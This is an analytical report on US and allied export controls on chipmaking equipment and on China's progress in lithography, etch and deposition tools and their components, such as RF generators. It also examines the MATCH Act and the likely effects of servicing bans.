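Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told senior ASML executives in several meetings that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. Other officials, speaking anonymously, said they had signs that ASML was not acting in good faith, and pointed to exports of EUV-related equipment. They would not show Bloomberg any evidence because the information was sensitive, and the Commerce Department did not answer when asked whether it had proof.

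ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. It added that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, are few and need constant servicing, so nobody could move or run one without ASML noticing.

ASML's argument is convincing for a complete production machine, because the fab that lost one would stop ordering collectors and other spares, and ASML's own engineers work there. The argument is weaker for parts, or for an early machine that a laboratory has retired. ASML's statement also covers only what ASML shipped, and Reuters had described parts reaching Shenzhen through dealers and intermediaries, so the statement could be true even if some of ASML's EUV hardware is in China. The officials might also have detected signs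 of the Shenzhen prototype, which former ASML engineers modelled on the company's machines. Until Washington publishes evidence, there is no good reason to believe that China has a complete ASML machine.

### How long will the stockpile last?

China's fabs do not depend on any of these projects yet, because they bought so many ASML machines while they could. In 2024 they spent €8.92 billion, 41% of ASML's system sales, according to Nikkei Asia. By the second quarter of 2026, China's share had fallen to 14%. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that about 350 of ASML's advanced scanners, worth more than $25 billion, are working in China.

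The memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to last about three years, according to Stanciuc. If imports had stopped in September 2026, their stockpiles would have lasted until late 2029, close to the 2030 date for the first chips from the EUV prototype. Those stockpiles would not necessarily help SMIC, which makes processors and has its own stock.

Machines already in use last much longer if their worn parts are replaced. Their lasers need new chambers from Cymer or Gigaphoton, so the ban on servicing that Congress is considering in the MATCH Act would affect these machines sooner than a ban on new sales.

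At 20 a year, replacing the 350 scanners with Chinese ones would take more than 17 years. If Aishengna met its targets and then doubled its output every year after 2027, its total would pass 350 in 2031. It would need several hundred good lenses to do that, and its suppliers may not have delivered any good ones yet.

### When could China catch up?

| Who | What they expect | What they see as the limit |
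|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype by 2028 | None stated |
| People close to the prototype | The same by 2030 | Optics |
| Langdao's staff | Mass production of an EUV source in 2029–2031 | Their forecast covers only the source |
| Jeff Koch, SemiAnalysis | EUV is feasible, with no date | Power, reliability and cleanliness of the source |
| Didier Scemama, BofA | Machines "good enough for China" in 5, 10 or 15 years | None named |
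| Korean EUV experts | Probably no viable EUV machine within ten years | The source is far too weak, among other hurdles |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML | "Many, many years" for EUV | Combining knowledge from many fields |
| @lithos_graphein | No Chinese equivalent of ASML's restricted immersion scanners by 2030 | Data from working machines, and control of the specification |

The Korean experts spoke to Jo (2026) for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled the excitement over an earlier Chinese 193-nanometre machine and said he still hasn't heard of it being used in mass production. Fouquet benefits if his machines sound impossible to copy, and Langdao benefits if its source sounds nearly ready.

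The forecasts differ partly because they define success differently. The 2028 and 2030 dates are for the first working chips, while the Koreans mean a machine that a chipmaker could use commercially. China could print a chip with EUV in 2030 and still have no commercial machine in 2036. Scemama's standard falls in between, since a government that cannot buy EUV machines may accept a slow and expensive one.

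@lithos_graphein, an engineer, thinks the main obstacle is a lack of data from working fabs rather than the parts. The engineer considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's, yet Nikon cannot get them into advanced fabs. ASML improves its machines with data they generate in customers' fabs, much of which the customers cannot see, and a newcomer has no such data. China can get round at least part of this problem because its chipmakers help local toolmakers in ways that Nikon's customers never have. An engineer at Naura told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers share the settings and data from their foreign machines with local toolmakers. They also keep using Chinese tools that ruin some of their wafers, because they fear losing access to foreign ones.

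They cannot supply the lens, however. If Aishengna delivers the 20 scanners planned for 2027 on time and they work, a Chinese company will probably have learned to make the lens, because that many second-hand immersion lenses of one type would be hard to find.

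## How far has China got with etch and deposition parts?

China's etch and deposition toolmakers have advanced faster than its parts suppliers. Chinese firms made roughly 30% of the etch and deposition tools that China bought in 2025, but less than 12% of the RF power systems sold there in 2024. Chinese suppliers are strongest in machined metal parts, while flow controllers and electrostatic chucks still come largely from abroad.

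### The tools are competitive

Naura, China's largest toolmaker, sells etch and deposition machines. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), in Shanghai, specialises in etching. Two people told Reuters that Naura was testing etch tools on SMIC's 7-nanometre line after succeeding at 14 nanometres (GDN Online). DigiTimes reported in August 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix had been testing AMEC's etch tools for about two years for possible use in their Chinese plants. In 2025 three Chinese toolmakers were among the world's 20 largest by sales, up from one in 2022 (Ma, 2026, *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap*).

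Estimates of the Chinese share of all tools vary widely. *China Semicap*, by Lin, Rasgon and colleagues at the investment firm Bernstein (2026), puts it at 21% in 2025, with 31% for dry etching and 27% for deposition. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2% for the same year. The China Semiconductor Industry Association gives 35%, up from 25% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

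The 35% is unlikely to be a share of the equipment in use, although some reports describe it that way. Fabs keep machines for many years, so that share could hardly rise by ten points in one year. The association may have counted machines rather than spending. Chinese tools tend to be cheaper, so their share of machines would be higher than their share of spending.

### What a domestic tool contains

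All these figures count a tool as Chinese if a Chinese company sells it. Suppose a chipmaker buys half its tools at home, and 60% of the parts in those tools, by value, are Chinese. The share of its spending on tools that is domestic in both the tool and its parts is

$$0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$$

If 70% of the components inside those parts are also Chinese, the share drops to 21%. These percentages are illustrative, but the 60% matches what AMEC said in 2024 about the share of parts for its etch tools that it sourced within China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to achieve 'basic' self-sufficiency for chip fab tools this summer*. AMEC's chairman, Gerald Yin, conceded that quality and reliability were still a problem.

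A part bought from a supplier in China may be made abroad. The Shenzhen company Hengyunchang (恒运昌) makes RF generators, but it also resells Japanese flow controllers and Japanese and German vacuum pumps. These imports brought in 82 million yuan in 2024, or 15% of its sales, according to its 2025 prospectus. A toolmaker that classified its purchases by the seller's address would count a Japanese flow controller bought from Hengyunchang as Chinese.

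An average by value also does not show whether the most important parts are included. The 60% could include every frame and chamber in the tool but none of the generators it needs to work.

### RF power

Hengyunchang's filings cite estimates by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Chinese companies had less than 7% of the Chinese market for RF generators and matching networks in 2023 and less than 12% in 2024. Foreign companies such as MKS and Advanced Energy held the rest, according to Hengyunchang's *2025年年度报告* (2026) ("2025 annual report").

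Frost & Sullivan valued the 2024 market at 6.56 billion yuan, or about $910 million, according to 华金证券's *恒运昌（688785.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026), a broker's report on the company's share sale. Hengyunchang sold 426 million yuan of these systems that year, which is

$$\frac{426}{6{,}560} \approx 6.5\%$$

of the market and more than half of what all Chinese makers sold. The true share is slightly lower because some of the systems went to makers of solar cells and displays.

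Such percentages depend heavily on the estimated size of the market. In *半导体射频电源专题* ("Semiconductor RF power supplies"), the analysts Zhu Ye and Zhang Yuying (2024) put China's market at $97 million in 2022, less than an eighth of Frost & Sullivan's figure for 2023. They may have left out matching networks. If the market had grown from their estimate by 11% a year, the rate they forecast worldwide, Hengyunchang would have had about half of it in 2024.

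It is also unclear whether Frost & Sullivan counts the generators that arrive inside imported tools. Suppose it does, and a quarter of the etch and deposition tools China bought in 2024 were Chinese. If only those tools had Chinese generators, a 12% share of all generators would mean

$$\frac{0.12}{0.25} = 48\%$$

of the generators in Chinese tools. Chinese toolmakers may therefore depend less on foreign RF power than the headline figure suggests.

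To do without foreign suppliers, Chinese makers would have to double their output if they equipped only Chinese tools, or increase it more than eightfold if they supplied the whole market. If they grew by 30% a quarter, the first would take about nine months and the second about two years, plus time for any remaining qualification. Hengyunchang ran above its rated capacity from 2022 to 2024. It rents less than 11,000 square metres, and Shenzhen's government has proposed a site where it could build its own factory.

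### Hengyunchang's weaknesses

Hengyunchang says its mass-produced systems match the second-newest generation from the leading foreign makers. It rates them for 7- to 14-nanometre chips, but in its prospectus a year earlier it rated the same series only for 14. Its newest series, for 5 nanometres and below, is still in testing. Hengyunchang spent 80 million yuan ($11 million) on research in 2025. MKS spent an average of $286 million a year from 2023 to 2025, but across many more products.

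Some parts in Hengyunchang's generators come from abroad. Since 2021 the company has adopted Chinese vacuum capacitors, ceramic capacitors and some Chinese chips. It has chosen Chinese replacements for all its components but has not finished testing them. A Chinese tool with a Chinese generator can therefore still depend on a foreign tier 2 company.

Hengyunchang also relies on very few customers. Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools, accounted for 63% of its sales in 2024, and the top five customers for 91%. No foreign toolmaker buys from it. Piotech in turn depends on Hengyunchang, its largest supplier of RF power systems in 2024. A fire at Hengyunchang could leave Piotech short of these systems, just as losing an American supplier could.

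Hengyunchang has stopped growing, at least for now. Its sales fell by 2% in 2025, which it blames on the timing of its customers' orders and trials. Frost & Sullivan's forecast implies that the market was growing by about 15% a year. If the market grew that much in 2025, and Hengyunchang's RF sales moved in line with its total sales, its share fell from 6.5% to about 5.5%. In the first quarter of 2026 its sales fell by 12% from a year earlier and its net profit halved (Hengyunchang, 2026).

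### Other parts

Machined parts are easier to replace because the toolmaker usually supplies the design, but they are less profitable to make. Fuchuang Precision (富创精密), in Shenyang, makes metal parts and gas systems for chipmaking tools. Its sales grew by 17% in 2025, to 3.54 billion yuan, yet it made its first annual loss since going public. Fuchuang's *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), a reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, shows that average prices, calculated from sales and volumes, fell by 60% for mechanical and electromechanical parts and by 23% for gas systems. The 60% drop probably reflects a shift to smaller parts as well as discounts.

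Toolmakers also add to the price pressure by undercutting each other. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports that gross margins fell at Naura and AMEC even as their sales reached records. Fuchuang's second-largest customer, which accounts for 17% of its sales, is a related company, so those sales are not evidence that Fuchuang can win business in open competition.

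Chucks are at an earlier stage. Xianfeng Jingke (先锋精科) supplies Naura, AMEC and Piotech with chambers, linings and heaters, including parts for tools used at 7 nanometres and below. It is still developing electrostatic chucks and ceramic heaters, according to *深度受益半导体设备多腔化趋势* (2026), a broker's report that recommends the company's shares.

China is further along with dry pumps. Zhongkeyi (中科仪), which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had sales of 1.29 billion yuan in 2025, including scientific instruments, according to Zhu Haibin's *中科仪（920186.BJ）* (2026). Hengyunchang has begun to develop its own sensor for flow controllers, but by the end of 2025 it had only first samples and had spent just 1.8 million yuan.

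Firm figures for domestic shares are scarce outside RF power. For flow controllers and valves, the table shows only an upper limit on Chinese makers' share of the world market, based on the leaders' estimates of their own shares. The real shares must be much lower, since other foreign companies also make these parts.

| Part | Measure of Chinese supply | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF generators and matching networks | Under 12% of the Chinese market | 2024 | Frost & Sullivan's estimate of sales |
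| Mass flow controllers | At most 40% of the world market | 2025 | What HORIBA's share leaves for everyone else |
| Vacuum valves | At most 30% of the world market | 2025 | What VAT's share leaves for everyone else |
| Dry pumps | Zhongkeyi's sales of 1.29 billion yuan | 2025 | Company revenue, including instruments |
| Electrostatic chucks and ceramic heaters | In development at Xianfeng Jingke | June 2026 | Broker's report |
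| Machined parts and gas systems | Fuchuang's sales of 3.54 billion yuan | 2025 | Company revenue |
| All parts of AMEC's etch tools | 60% sourced within China | 2024 | AMEC's own statement |

The brokerage CITIC Securities similarly judged in April 2026 that China makes only a small share of the key components it uses and is still in the early stages of replacing high-end imports, according to GMT8 Press' *CITIC Securities* (2026). The worldwide shortage of parts may help Chinese suppliers. Caitong Securities, another brokerage, said in August that the shortage was bringing them orders, according to Webull.

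### Beijing's targets count tools

Chipmakers that want state approval to build or expand a fab must show that at least half of their equipment will come from Chinese suppliers, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The government has not published the rule. StratNews Global's *China enforces 50% local equipment rule for chipmakers* reports that companies prove compliance through their procurement tenders and that officials often reject plans that fall short. Officials allow exceptions for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are scarce, and eventually want fabs to use only domestic equipment.

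China also aims for Chinese tools to make up 70% of the equipment for mature chips by 2027, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026).

As reported, both targets apply to equipment and do not mention parts, so a Naura tool with an American generator would presumably count as fully Chinese. If the parts in its Chinese tools were 60% domestic, as in the earlier example, a fab that met the 70% target would be only 42% domestic once parts are counted. The unpublished rule may contain conditions on parts that nobody has reported, but a tender normally shows who sells a tool, not who made its parts.

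The 50% rule has helped toolmakers. One of Reuters' sources said it had sped up Naura's progress in etching by forcing the company to improve. The rule's effect on parts makers is less certain. More sales of Chinese tools create more demand for parts, but a toolmaker that has to pass a fab's tests quickly has good reason to keep a foreign generator that already works. The threat of losing foreign supplies gives it a stronger reason to switch.

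### Why progress is faster than in lithography

Lithography is well behind. Bernstein's Lin and colleagues put the Chinese share of lithography tools in the low single digits. Tom's Hardware gives 18%, which is hard to reconcile with the money spent. According to its article *China tells chipmakers to use homegrown chipmaking tools*, state-linked chipmakers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and components in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan. That is an average of 2 million yuan per order, or less than $300,000, so most of the orders must have been for parts or very simple machines. The total is about 1% of what Chinese fabs spent on ASML's systems in 2024.

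Volume explains much of the difference. Richard Chang, the founder of the chipmaker SMIC, said in May 2026 that SMIC alone had bought at least 800 machines from AMEC, according to TrendForce. A supplier that needs to run 300 parts for a year without failure could test them all in a fraction of those machines. At China's planned 2027 rate of 20 immersion scanners a year, a lens maker would need 15 years just to deliver 300 lenses.

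Trials are also easier, because a fab can replace the generator on one chamber, compare the wafers and put the old generator back, which it can't do with a scanner's lens. Hengyunchang replaced an imported generator in an etch tool at SMIC in 2021, and the generator and matching network in one of SMIC's deposition tools in 2022. American export rules had cut Chinese fabs off from spare parts and repairs, so the fabs risked little by trying Chinese parts. Hengyunchang began joint development with Piotech in 2018 and received volume orders from it in 2020.

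Even so, Chang and Yin together asked chipmakers on state television in May 2026 to give toolmakers more trial time on working production lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking*.

Chinese engineers also have several foreign RF generator designs to learn from. At least four established companies make the generators, and Hengyunchang repairs imported ones for Chinese fabs, so its staff have a reason to open them up. By contrast, the only working designs for immersion lenses are Zeiss's and Nikon's.

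The Chinese share of RF power rose by five percentage points between 2023 and 2024. At that rate, it would reach half the market in about 2032, but Hengyunchang's sales have fallen since 2024, so it could take longer.

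## Do export controls on components work?

American controls on components have probably slowed Chinese toolmakers less than they have changed who sells them parts. The United States bars American firms from supplying most Chinese toolmakers, but Japanese and European firms can still legally sell them most parts. The MATCH Act, which Congress could pass before the end of 2026, aims to close this gap. Nobody has tried controls that cover all the main supplier countries, so the case for them rests on forecasts.

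### What the United States restricts

The first American controls on chipmaking equipment targeted individual chipmakers. The US government put Fujian Jinhua, a maker of memory chips, on its Entity List in 2018 and SMIC in 2020. Exporters need a licence to send American goods to anyone on the list, and the government often refuses to grant one.

Much broader controls followed in October 2022. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, describes them in testimony to a House subcommittee. Chris McGuire worked on export controls in the White House and the State Department before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, so he is well informed but has a stake in their success. He divides the rules into four groups:

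- No American company may send certain advanced tools anywhere in China, or sophisticated components specially designed for them.
- Chinese fabs that make advanced chips may not receive any American tools, even simple ones.
- Americans may not service equipment in those fabs.
- American companies may not sell parts to most Chinese toolmakers, because the Commerce Department has put them on the Entity List.

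In December 2024 the department added 140 organisations to the list, including many of the toolmakers, such as Naura and Piotech. That month it extended the foreign direct product rule, because toolmakers had been using subsidiaries abroad to sell to listed Chinese fabs. The rule now covers foreign-made tools that contain any American part, or any part made directly with American technology or equipment. Every tool contains chips, and advanced chips come from factories with American machines, so McGuire considers it almost impossible to design a tool that escapes the rule.

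But the rule exempts goods made in 33 allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Biden administration exempted them while urging their governments to tighten their own controls. Even without the exemption, the rule would not stop most parts from reaching Chinese toolmakers, because it covers advanced tools and deliveries to listed fabs.

### The gap in allied controls

Allied governments restrict components specially designed for tools that they control for export to anywhere in China. McGuire told Congress that they otherwise let their companies supply Chinese toolmakers. Japan is the most important of these allies because it and the United States are the two largest suppliers of subsystems. Many tools can use subsystems from several makers, so a Chinese toolmaker that can no longer buy an RF generator from MKS may be able to get one from Daihen in Japan or Comet in Switzerland,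 a substitution known as backfilling.

A simple example shows how much depends on the allies. Suppose American companies supply 60% of the RF power systems that Chinese toolmakers need, allied companies 28% and Chinese companies 12%. Only the 12% is close to a published estimate. Suppose also that every supplier still allowed to sell can double its deliveries each year. The table shows how much of their needs the toolmakers could then meet:

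| Who stops selling | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| American and allied companies | 24% | 48% | 96% |

A ban by the United States alone causes a modest shortage that ends in the second year, while a joint ban causes a severe one that lasts about three years. The time needed to qualify replacements would lengthen both shortages, but stockpiles would shorten them, and RF systems are small enough to store. At 2024 prices, a year's supply of foreign RF systems for the whole Chinese market would cost about $800 million.

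The joint ban would also do less damage if, as is possible, Chinese companies already make about half the generators in Chinese tools.

American suppliers lose their Chinese business whether the United States imposes controls alone or with other countries. If it acts alone, much of that business goes to their Japanese and European competitors, who can use the profits to develop better products.

### Why target toolmakers?

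Supporters of component controls want to slow the Chinese toolmakers that could one day replace ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. A ban that covers only foreign tools gives these toolmakers more customers, and helps them grow if they can still buy the foreign parts they need to meet the demand. Withholding one essential part can delay a whole machine.

McGuire said in 2025 that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90-nanometre chips, a generation that dates from 2004. The scanners now on trial at SMIC may soon make that estimate out of date. If they do, parts will matter more, because China would have usable tools of its own for more chipmaking steps and would mainly need to build enough of them.

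Parts are harder to police than machines, however. A flow controller, unlike an EUV scanner, fits in a suitcase, and makers of solar cells and displays use similar ones. Still, a laboratory like the one in Shenzhen needs parts for only one machine, whereas a toolmaker like Naura needs a steady supply with technical support and a warranty. Smuggling is more likely to raise a toolmaker's costs than to meet those needs.

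### How the MATCH Act treats parts

The bill's full name is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. In June 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed adding a detailed version to the annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would restrict parts in two ways.

Officials would first have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment and components. An item qualifies if no "country of concern" (China is one) makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to those of American and allied products. Officials would have to consider electrostatic chucks, DUV light sources, optics, lasers, and certain RF generators and matching networks. To leave one of these off the list, they would have to explain their method and certify that the US government has no information indicating that the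 item qualifies. A single contrary assessment in an agency's files could prevent them from certifying this, so most of the named parts would probably be listed.

The named parts do not include flow controllers or vacuum valves, even though HORIBA holds more than half of the market for flow controllers and VAT holds more than half of the market for vacuum valves. Officials could add both, because the named parts are only examples.

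RF generators would be hard to judge, because officials would have to decide whether Hengyunchang's products, which the company says are one generation behind, count as comparable, and whether the Chinese makers' small market share counts as high volume. An April version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), required officials to compare Chinese products with those of the global market leader. The June wording might let them accept a Chinese product that matches a more ordinary American one. A Chinese supplier that exaggerates its progress would then give Washington a reason to lift the restriction on its foreign competitors.

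The June text also treats every Chinese toolmaker as a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility", the same category as an advanced fab. Exporters would need a licence to send these facilities any item subject to American law, and officials would normally refuse it. This could block parts that are not on the chokepoint list, including cheap ones.

The United States can most easily apply its export controls to a foreign part if the part contains chips. Japanese generators and flow controllers do, but ceramic plates and rubber seals do not. To control plates and seals, officials would need another American connection, such as American software or equipment in the factory that made them. McGuire's argument that no tool can escape the rule therefore does not hold for every part. Unless the Japanese government cooperates, Japanese chuck makers may be harder to control than Japanese generator makers.

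The text also mentions the indirect method of restricting what foreign toolmakers do with American components. Washington could influence which DUV machines ASML sells to China by attaching conditions to the EUV light sources that ASML builds in San Diego.

The measure would give allied governments 240 days to adopt matching controls, and the commerce secretary could extend the deadline once by up to 60 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to the goods of any country that had not adopted them, until it did. McGuire had recommended much the same approach, which he compares to how the United States built its coalition for controls on Russia in 2022. The measure would expire after five years and would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

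### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Senators Ricketts, Kim, Risch and Schumer had introduced it in the U.S. Senate in April as *S. 4281* (2026). In July, lawmakers moved to add it to the defence bill with two other chip measures, which Beijing denounced, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg, reports that his approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to include them in the defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century and hopes to vote on this one before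 the holidays. The MATCH Act is therefore likely to pass, but a late change is possible. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to keep a different chip measure out of that year's defence bill.

The versions differ on several points:

| | Senate bill, April | House text, June | Compromise, as reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies covered | CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC | Makers of advanced chips, and every Chinese toolmaker | Final text not yet published |
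| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Servicing | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed |

The Senate column is based on a summary from Senator Kim's office, except for servicing. For parts suppliers, the House's clause on toolmakers matters most. If the compromise leaves it out, a Japanese company might still be able to sell Naura any part that is not on the chokepoint list.

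### Spare parts and servicing

A limit on servicing could affect Chinese fabs sooner than a ban on new machines. The June text defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training, and advice by telephone or computer. Spare parts for covered fabs would also need export licences.

Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing rules from a ban to a licence requirement. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because although Kim's office described the original bill as a ban, the text published by the U.S. Congress already called for licences "with a policy of denying" them. If the compromise keeps that policy, ASML will be little better off. If it drops the policy, the US government could approve servicing case by case and use the approvals as leverage with China or the Netherlands.

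Allied companies still have staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help. If about 350 advanced ASML scanners are at work in China, and China builds 20 of its own in 2027 as planned, the total would shrink only if more than

$$\frac{20}{350} \approx 5.7\%$$

of the ASML machines failed for good that year. If 20% failed each year, China would lose 70 in the first year and about half of them within three. Fabs could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines. The real failure rate is unknown, and a new Chinese scanner would not fully replace an ASML one.

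The one partial precedent is the halt in maintenance after the rules of October 2022, when American companies stopped all on-site and remote servicing at advanced Chinese fabs. The fabs kept running, and McGuire himself says they expanded. Allied firms kept servicing their own machines, and Chinese companies such as Hengyunchang repaired some foreign parts and replaced others. This suggests that fabs can keep plasma tools running without the original maker's help. Scanners would be harder to keep running, because only the company that made a DUV laser can supply new chambers for it.

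### European objections

The Dutch government wants to make its own decisions on export controls. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the US MATCH Act "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen objected to "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect" (The News International, 2026, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

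The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to negotiate export controls. The White House has told European officials that Congress is behind the MATCH Act, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* ("US Congress pushes MATCH Act").

These objections are mainly about sovereignty and money, but they also affect whether controls work. American officials can't inspect every shipment that leaves Rotterdam or Yokohama, so they need help from Dutch and Japanese customs officers. A government that thinks Washington has overridden it may put less effort into enforcement.

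IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the controls could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. JP Morgan expects them to cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026, so the bank presumably expects ASML to keep some Chinese business or find other buyers.

While demand exceeds ASML's planned output, the company should easily find chipmakers elsewhere to take many of the scanners that China could no longer buy. Its income from servicing machines in China would be harder to replace, and in a slump ASML would have trouble replacing either the sales or the service income.

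### Would China catch up sooner?

ASML argues that a cut-off would speed up China's own toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) ("US plans tighter controls; Dutch parliament backs ASML"). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese fabs did begin trying Hengyunchang's generators after American rules cut them off from spare parts.

Faster indigenization does not by itself make the controls a failure. Suppose Chinese toolmakers would otherwise depend on foreign parts for another ten years. A joint ban cuts their output by 30% but makes them independent after six. They lose

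$$6 \times 0.30 = 1.8$$

years' worth of output, and the supplier countries lose their leverage four years early. Whether that is a good trade depends mainly on how much the next six years matter. McGuire thinks they matter a great deal because of AI. He expects Huawei's best AI chip to fall from 20% of the power of Nvidia's best in 2025 to 4% by the end of 2027. Someone who expects a long rivalry might prefer to keep China dependent for longer.

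### What has happened since the controls began

Buyers respond to the threat of controls as well as to the controls themselves. China bought 15 to 20 of ASML's immersion DUV scanners a year in 2021 and 2022, but 90 in 2024, about 70% of all those ASML sold that year. Some of the 90 went to new fabs that China would have built anyway, but it probably stockpiled many of them.

The MATCH Act would give China time to stockpile again. At the 2024 rate, China could buy another 37 scanners during the allies' 150-day response period, or 74 during the 300-day maximum in the June text, though ASML's full order book would keep the actual numbers lower. Parts are easier to stockpile than scanners, so the delay may weaken controls on components even more than controls on scanners.

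The evidence of backfilling comes from the House committee's 2025 investigation, which McGuire cites. Between 2022 and 2024, the revenue of ASML and Tokyo Electron from Chinese customers that American firms could not freely supply more than tripled, while their total revenue from China grew by 50%. These customers' share of the two companies' Chinese sales therefore at least doubled:

$$\frac{3}{1.5} = 2$$

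Only some of this growth can be backfilling. No American company makes scanners like ASML's, so ASML did not take those sales from an American rival. Tokyo Electron does compete with Applied Materials and Lam Research, but the combined figure does not show how much of the growth was Tokyo Electron's. The figure also covers whole tools, so it is only indirect evidence about parts.

McGuire cites a slowdown in American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs in the three months after December 2024 as a sign that the extended foreign direct product rule works. The rule probably stopped some sales through subsidiaries. But three months is short, and fabs that had just stocked up would have bought less anyway. The Japanese and Dutch companies were exempt, so the slowdown does not show how they would respond.

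Chinese toolmakers have kept growing. McGuire puts their share of the home market at 14% in 2023 and says their market share had more than doubled since 2020. If that refers to the home market, their share in 2020 was below 7%. Bernstein estimates 21% for 2025. Because these figures come from different sources, they don't reliably show whether growth sped up or slowed after 2023. Calculated from them, the share rose by somewhat more than 2 percentage points a year before 2023 and 3.5 a year afterwards, but its relative growth fell from at least 26% a year to 22%.

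Parts do not seem to have become very scarce after December 2024. A severe shortage should have hurt toolmakers' sales, but Naura and AMEC both had record sales in 2025. Toolmakers short of generators should also have ordered more from Hengyunchang as its foreign competitors withdrew, but its sales fell in 2025 and again in early 2026. Its customers may have been using up stocks, buying from Japanese and European companies or, as Hengyunchang says of 2025, just ordering at different times.

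Chinese toolmakers might report more shortages in 2026, but these would be hard to interpret because toolmakers everywhere are short of parts.

McGuire's best evidence that controls work is China's lag in chipmaking. China was two generations behind the leading chipmakers in 2019 and three behind in 2025, and it could not make chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale. Controls very likely contributed to this. But the most important control is the ban on EUV machines, which dates from 2019 and would have held China back even if its toolmakers could have bought every part they wanted.

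### What would a fair test look like?

A simple comparison of Chinese toolmakers' sales before and after the component controls cannot isolate their effect, because nobody can observe how the toolmakers would have done without the controls. They might have grown faster with American parts, or more slowly because fabs would have had less reason to buy Chinese tools. Beijing also introduced its own policies in the same years, including the rule that half of a new fab's equipment must be domestic.

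Comparing toolmakers on the Entity List with unlisted ones would not tell us much about whether the controls work. The Commerce Department chose which companies to list, and it had good reason to pick the strongest. If listed companies grew faster, that might only mean they were stronger to begin with.

A better test would compare parts that came mainly from the United States with parts that came mainly from Japan. Both kinds face the same Chinese policies and the same boom, but American controls restrict the first much more. Suppose Chinese makers' share of the home market rises by 8 percentage points for the American parts and by 3 for the Japanese ones. If both would otherwise have risen equally, the controls account for

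$$8 - 3 = 5\ \text{percentage points}$$

of indigenization. The same method could measure the harm, by comparing how long toolmakers wait for each kind of part.

The assumption that both shares would have risen equally is a weak point, because a ceramic chuck may be harder to copy than a generator. Researchers could test it by checking whether the two shares moved together before 2022, but they would need yearly figures for each part, which are scarce outside RF power.

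## Can buyers and governments create a second source?

Most parts of a chipmaking tool already have a second source, or one would be fairly cheap to qualify. A second maker of EUV optics would probably cost more than the protection is worth, and larger stocks or a spare plant would be cheaper. New technologies could replace some of today's sole suppliers, but they are years from volume production or suited to only part of the work. They would also create new sole suppliers.

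### What is protection worth?

The sums in this comparison are illustrative unless they come from a named source. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that ASML loses its supply of EUV optics for a year, and that this would cost ASML and its customers €10 billion. The expected loss is

$$0.02 \times €10\ \text{billion} = €200\ \text{million a year}$$

which is the most that protection is worth, even if it works perfectly.

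A permanent loss of €10 billion is plausible, but the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* puts the price of an EUV machine at $225 million and the wafers it can help produce at more than $650 million a year. If the 65 standard machines planned for 2026 never arrived, chipmakers would lose about half a year's production per machine on average, or $21 billion in total. They would recover some of that later, and the wafers also need many other machines, so the permanent loss would be smaller.

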